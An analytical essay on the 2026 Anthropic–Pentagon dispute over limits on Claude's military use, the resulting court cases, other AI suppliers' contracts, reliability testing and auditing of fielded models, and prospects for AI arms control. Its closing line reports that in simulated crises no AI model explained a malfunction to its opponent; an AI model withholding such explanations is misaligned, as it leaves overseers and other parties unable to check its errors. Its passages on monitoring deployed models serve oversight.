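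*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through shared networks, in which AI helps interpret incoming information, also aims to include nuclear command and communications. The Senate bill would forbid the military to let AI decide on nuclear use but, like the narrower promise, would still allow AI to interpret the information behind that decision.

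### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes both sides' documents.

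That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Hegseth's strategy made "any lawful use" a standard clause for all the department's AI contracts.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use emergency powers to compel it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and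 others six months to phase them out. Claude was still in Maven when the war on Iran began the following morning.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties. In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the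 risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems after the September ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

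### Who should decide what a model may do?

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president and Congress makes the law, so a software company should not add rules of its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. No commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier during an attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the related point that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

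Anthropic feared that the department would conduct mass surveillance or remove people from targeting decisions, but the department said publicly that it intended to do neither (Fortune, 2026). If that was true, the dispute was mainly about who could change that policy later.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the military makes military decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on practical grounds, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. His objection to surveillance was mostly one of principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

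Amodei is probably right about the weapons, because a model whose advice on the same crisis can differ between runs is poorly suited to choosing targets alone. But tests can measure reliability. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its view rested on training and testing, yet the public statement contains no results. If the company published its error rates, the department would have to answer them with evidence. The Pentagon's argument is stronger on surveillance, since Congress can change an outdated law.

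The weakness in the Pentagon's position is that elected lawmakers have decided so little. Most American rules on autonomous weapons are the department's own policy, so "any lawful use" largely leaves the limits to the officials who want to use the model. A statute such as the Senate's draft would make the democratic argument much more convincing. That argument also supports buying from another supplier more than it supports punishing the company. Amodei had accepted such a switch and offered to help with it.

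Both sides raised the models' unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. That may justify caution about Claude, but it applies equally to the models that replaced it. The government conceded this in the California case, and its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

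Anthropic could not have enforced its limits, because they existed only in the contract and the company could neither see the military's prompts nor switch off a model once it was installed.

Neither limit covered the uses most relevant to miscalculation, mistaken strikes and weaker checks. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the work Claude was already doing for national security agencies. Claude could have wrongly summarized an enemy's intentions, or helped build a strike file from an outdated database entry, without any breach of the terms Anthropic was defending.

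### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are now on GenAI.mil. According to Amodei, the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and the January strategy required that clause in AI contracts within 180 days, by early July. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The basic term for all three companies is therefore almost certainly "any lawful use".

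OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer" as well. In an internal memo published by *The Information*, Amodei called it "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because he was writing about a rival that had just won the business. A technical safeguard that stopped forbidden requests could even be stronger than Anthropic's contract terms, but its value depends on what it blocks and who can turn it off. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

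A limit that only one supplier insists on is easy to avoid when others sell a similar product. NSPM-11 has since made such limits riskier for any company. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised clients that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict government use. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the threshold is a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and waivers can last up to a year. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling models already in use. That rule is reasonable on its own, because losing a model during a battle could endanger soldiers and civilians. Together, though, the two rules leave a supplier with little influence after the sale except through the quality of its model.

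### What testing could establish

Installed Claude models do not change by themselves, according to evidence in the California case that the government did not rebut. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it completely replaces the old one. Test results can therefore stay useful as long as the model, its instructions and its data sources remain the same. The Pentagon shortens that period when it installs new models soon after their release.

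Rare failures still take many runs to find. If a model makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 answers, testers need about 3,000 runs of a task for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, or 150,000 answers for 50 tasks. CSIS and Scale AI collected more than twice that many for their nuclear benchmark, so producing them is easy. The main difficulty is judging them, because a written plan has no answer key. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Testers would need to check most answers automatically and have experts review a sample that includes every answer recommending force.

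An auditor could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the fielded model is the one that passed testing. The fingerprints differ if anyone has altered even one number in the model. The auditor could also read logs of how long officers spent reviewing each file. These checks would help most with warfighting errors and the slow decline in review times, but they depend on access that a military would give only to its own inspectors and perhaps a close ally.

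### Arms control without anything to measure

Rivals need evidence of compliance that neither side can fake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads.

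No instrument can verify limits on a targeting model. A missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program chose its target, and a state could show inspectors one model and run another elsewhere. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has not produced evidence that experts on both sides would accept. The paper also cites an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies lead AI development, that software needs less physical infrastructure than warheads, and that the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating. Even nuclear arms control has weakened, since the New START treaty, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

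The paper concludes that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggests starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed cuts. It also recommends that AI researchers lead the technical work on verification. Starting with confidence-building measures is sensible because governments can share test methods or announce what they will not automate before anyone knows how to verify a treaty, though such promises depend on governments choosing to keep them.

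An agreement on accidents looks more achievable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and regular meetings to manage dangerous encounters between their navies, without limiting either fleet. A similar agreement could commit each side to tell the other quickly when a system has malfunctioned or a strike has hit the wrong place. The other side might suspect a lie, but it could check the explanation before retaliating. In Payne's simulated crises, no model ever gave its opponent such an explanation.
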